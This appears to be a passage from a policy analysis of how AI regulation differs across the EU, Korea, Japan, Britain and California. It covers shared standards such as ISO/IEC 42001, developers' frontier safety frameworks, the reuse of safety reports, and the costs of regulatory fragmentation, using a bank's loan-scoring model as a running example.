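*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy documents of AI developers and found that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly cited the EU AI Act. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, since a developer would more naturally describe its safety tests in a safety report. The study also found that the EU's older privacy law had clearly shaped these documents.

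AI rules could plausibly spread less than privacy rules did. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument that companies rebuilt their data systems to meet EU privacy law and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents only for Europe, which costs little. Schwab and colleagues also cite Iradukunda's opposing argument that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to change for each market.

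Each argument fits one part of the example. The developer would probably keep the same safeguards against weapons misuse in every country, but it could easily skip a long risk report in countries that don't require one. The bank could run a fairness test in London but not in Seoul, because each branch would adapt its scoring to local loans.

### Shared standards and shared methods

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including areas such as policy, roles, impact assessment, data and suppliers. An accredited outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. If regulators in several countries accepted the certificate, a company wouldn't have to prove the same things to each one. But accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026) finds little evidence so far of how widely companies have adopted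 it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 can't replace the standard Europe is drafting for its AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation, while the European standard manages risks to people outside it. The risk to the bank might be the interest it loses by refusing good customers, while the risk to the applicant is losing a home. The contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 does include impact assessment, but certifying how a bank manages AI doesn't show that its scores are fair.

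Companies don't yet get the full benefit of shared standards. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes security teams working on ISO/IEC 42001, engineers using the American NIST framework and lawyers interpreting the EU's Act, each with their own inventory and risk register. It proposes a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one framework to its equivalents in the others. The bank could then run one test for unequal refusals and file the result under all three frameworks.

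Cooperation between AI safety institutes has aligned their methods more than it has aligned national laws. In the joint exercises that Singapore helped lead, institutes worked on shared tasks and found where their methods failed in different languages. But the exercises imposed no duties on developers, and most of the institutes couldn't have enforced any.

Developers' own safety frameworks probably do the most to bring national duties for frontier models closer together. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. The frameworks commonly describe model evaluations and set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protections. Two jurisdictions have now given them legal weight. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers that sign the EU's code of practice must supply a framework to the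 European AI Office, and California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

The risk of a fine in California could also weaken developers' frameworks. A developer with a single worldwide framework risks that fine if it promises more than it has to and falls short, so it has a reason to promise less. These frameworks are already weak. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds and that no standardised outside audits check whether developers follow them.

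### Can one file satisfy several regimes?

Suppose the developer of the example model has written a full safety report and wants to use that report in Korea, Japan and Britain. The table applies the incident rules in MSIT's August draft and assumes that the model counts as high-performance AI in Korea.

| Part of the report | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Reusable once it follows MSIT's counting method | Not needed now | Not needed |
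| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Reusable, with tests in Korean added | Reusable in voluntary reports, with tests in Japanese added | Useful background, but the institute runs its own tests |
| Effects on fundamental rights | Needed | Covered by voluntary guidelines | Not needed from the developer |
| Incident plan | Needs a 24-hour deadline for reporting to MSIT | Reusable; a reporting duty is only proposed | Reusable; reporting to the institute is voluntary |

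The most expensive parts of a risk assessment are also the easiest to reuse. A test of whether a model can break into a network gives the same result for every government, provided the model and its safeguards are the same. The developer could also reuse much of this material in its voluntary report under the Hiroshima Process.

The largest addition developers would need to make to their frameworks for Korea is a section on rights. These frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, but Korea's draft notice also counts infringements of fundamental rights as risks. A developer that submitted only its standard framework would probably leave out discrimination. Developers would also need to test their models in Korean, and large foreign companies would need a representative in Korea.

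In Britain, the institute mainly needs access to the model. A report can help testers decide where to look, but they can't use it to check the developer's claims independently.

The bank could reuse less of its British data protection assessment. It could use the method, the list of possible harms and perhaps some safeguards in its Korean assessment, but it would have to measure the error rates again. Korean applicants have different jobs, credit histories and reasons for employment gaps, so a system that treats people with such gaps fairly in Britain could treat them unfairly in Korea.

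### Is fragmentation the main cost?

Frederico Costa of Amazon Web Services (AWS) told a Korean audience in October 2026 that differences between countries' rules often cost companies more than the rules themselves. According to 심, he argued that companies have to rebuild the same service slightly differently for each market. He proposed that countries base their rules on international standards so that companies can reuse their compliance work. AWS sells AI services in many countries and would save money if countries adopted his proposal.

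Costa cited research by Strand Partners that found European companies spend about 40% of their technology budgets on compliance. More than two-thirds were unsure which duties applied to them, and companies facing this uncertainty tended to cut their planned AI investment by about 20%. These figures don't show that differences between countries are the main cost, because a company can spend heavily on compliance, or be unsure of its duties, under a single unclear law.

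A hypothetical calculation shows when Costa is likely to be right. Suppose the example developer spends 2,000 working days on tests it can reuse and 100 days on local work in each of three countries. Local work is then 300 of 2,300 days, or 13%. A small company selling a recruitment tool might need only 50 days for reusable tests and 30 for each country, so local work would be 90 of 140 days, or 64%. Small companies with ordinary products therefore have a stronger complaint about fragmentation than frontier developers do, and they can less easily afford lawyers in every market.

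Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues for keeping some differences. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, so governments can try different ones, watch each other's results and copy what succeeds. Crum bases this on the characteristics of AI and the text of the EU's Act, and doesn't test whether governments learn from each other this way. But the argument is persuasive for assessment methods, where testers disagree about how to judge an answer.

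A single standard adopted now could also be weak. If every country accepted developers' current frameworks as sufficient, companies would have much less paperwork, but those frameworks scored a median of 18% in an outside review. A government that wanted stricter requirements would then have to persuade the others or depart from the standard.

Countries could make evidence easier to compare without adopting the same duties. *Position* (2026) proposes standard "nutrition labels" that give comparable measures of a system's bias, energy use and data sources. A similar label for loan scoring could give the rate of wrongful refusals for each group, calculated the same way everywhere. Korea and Britain could then set different limits, and each could see how the other's banks performed. This would work only if banks had to produce the figures, which most of the ten countries don't require.
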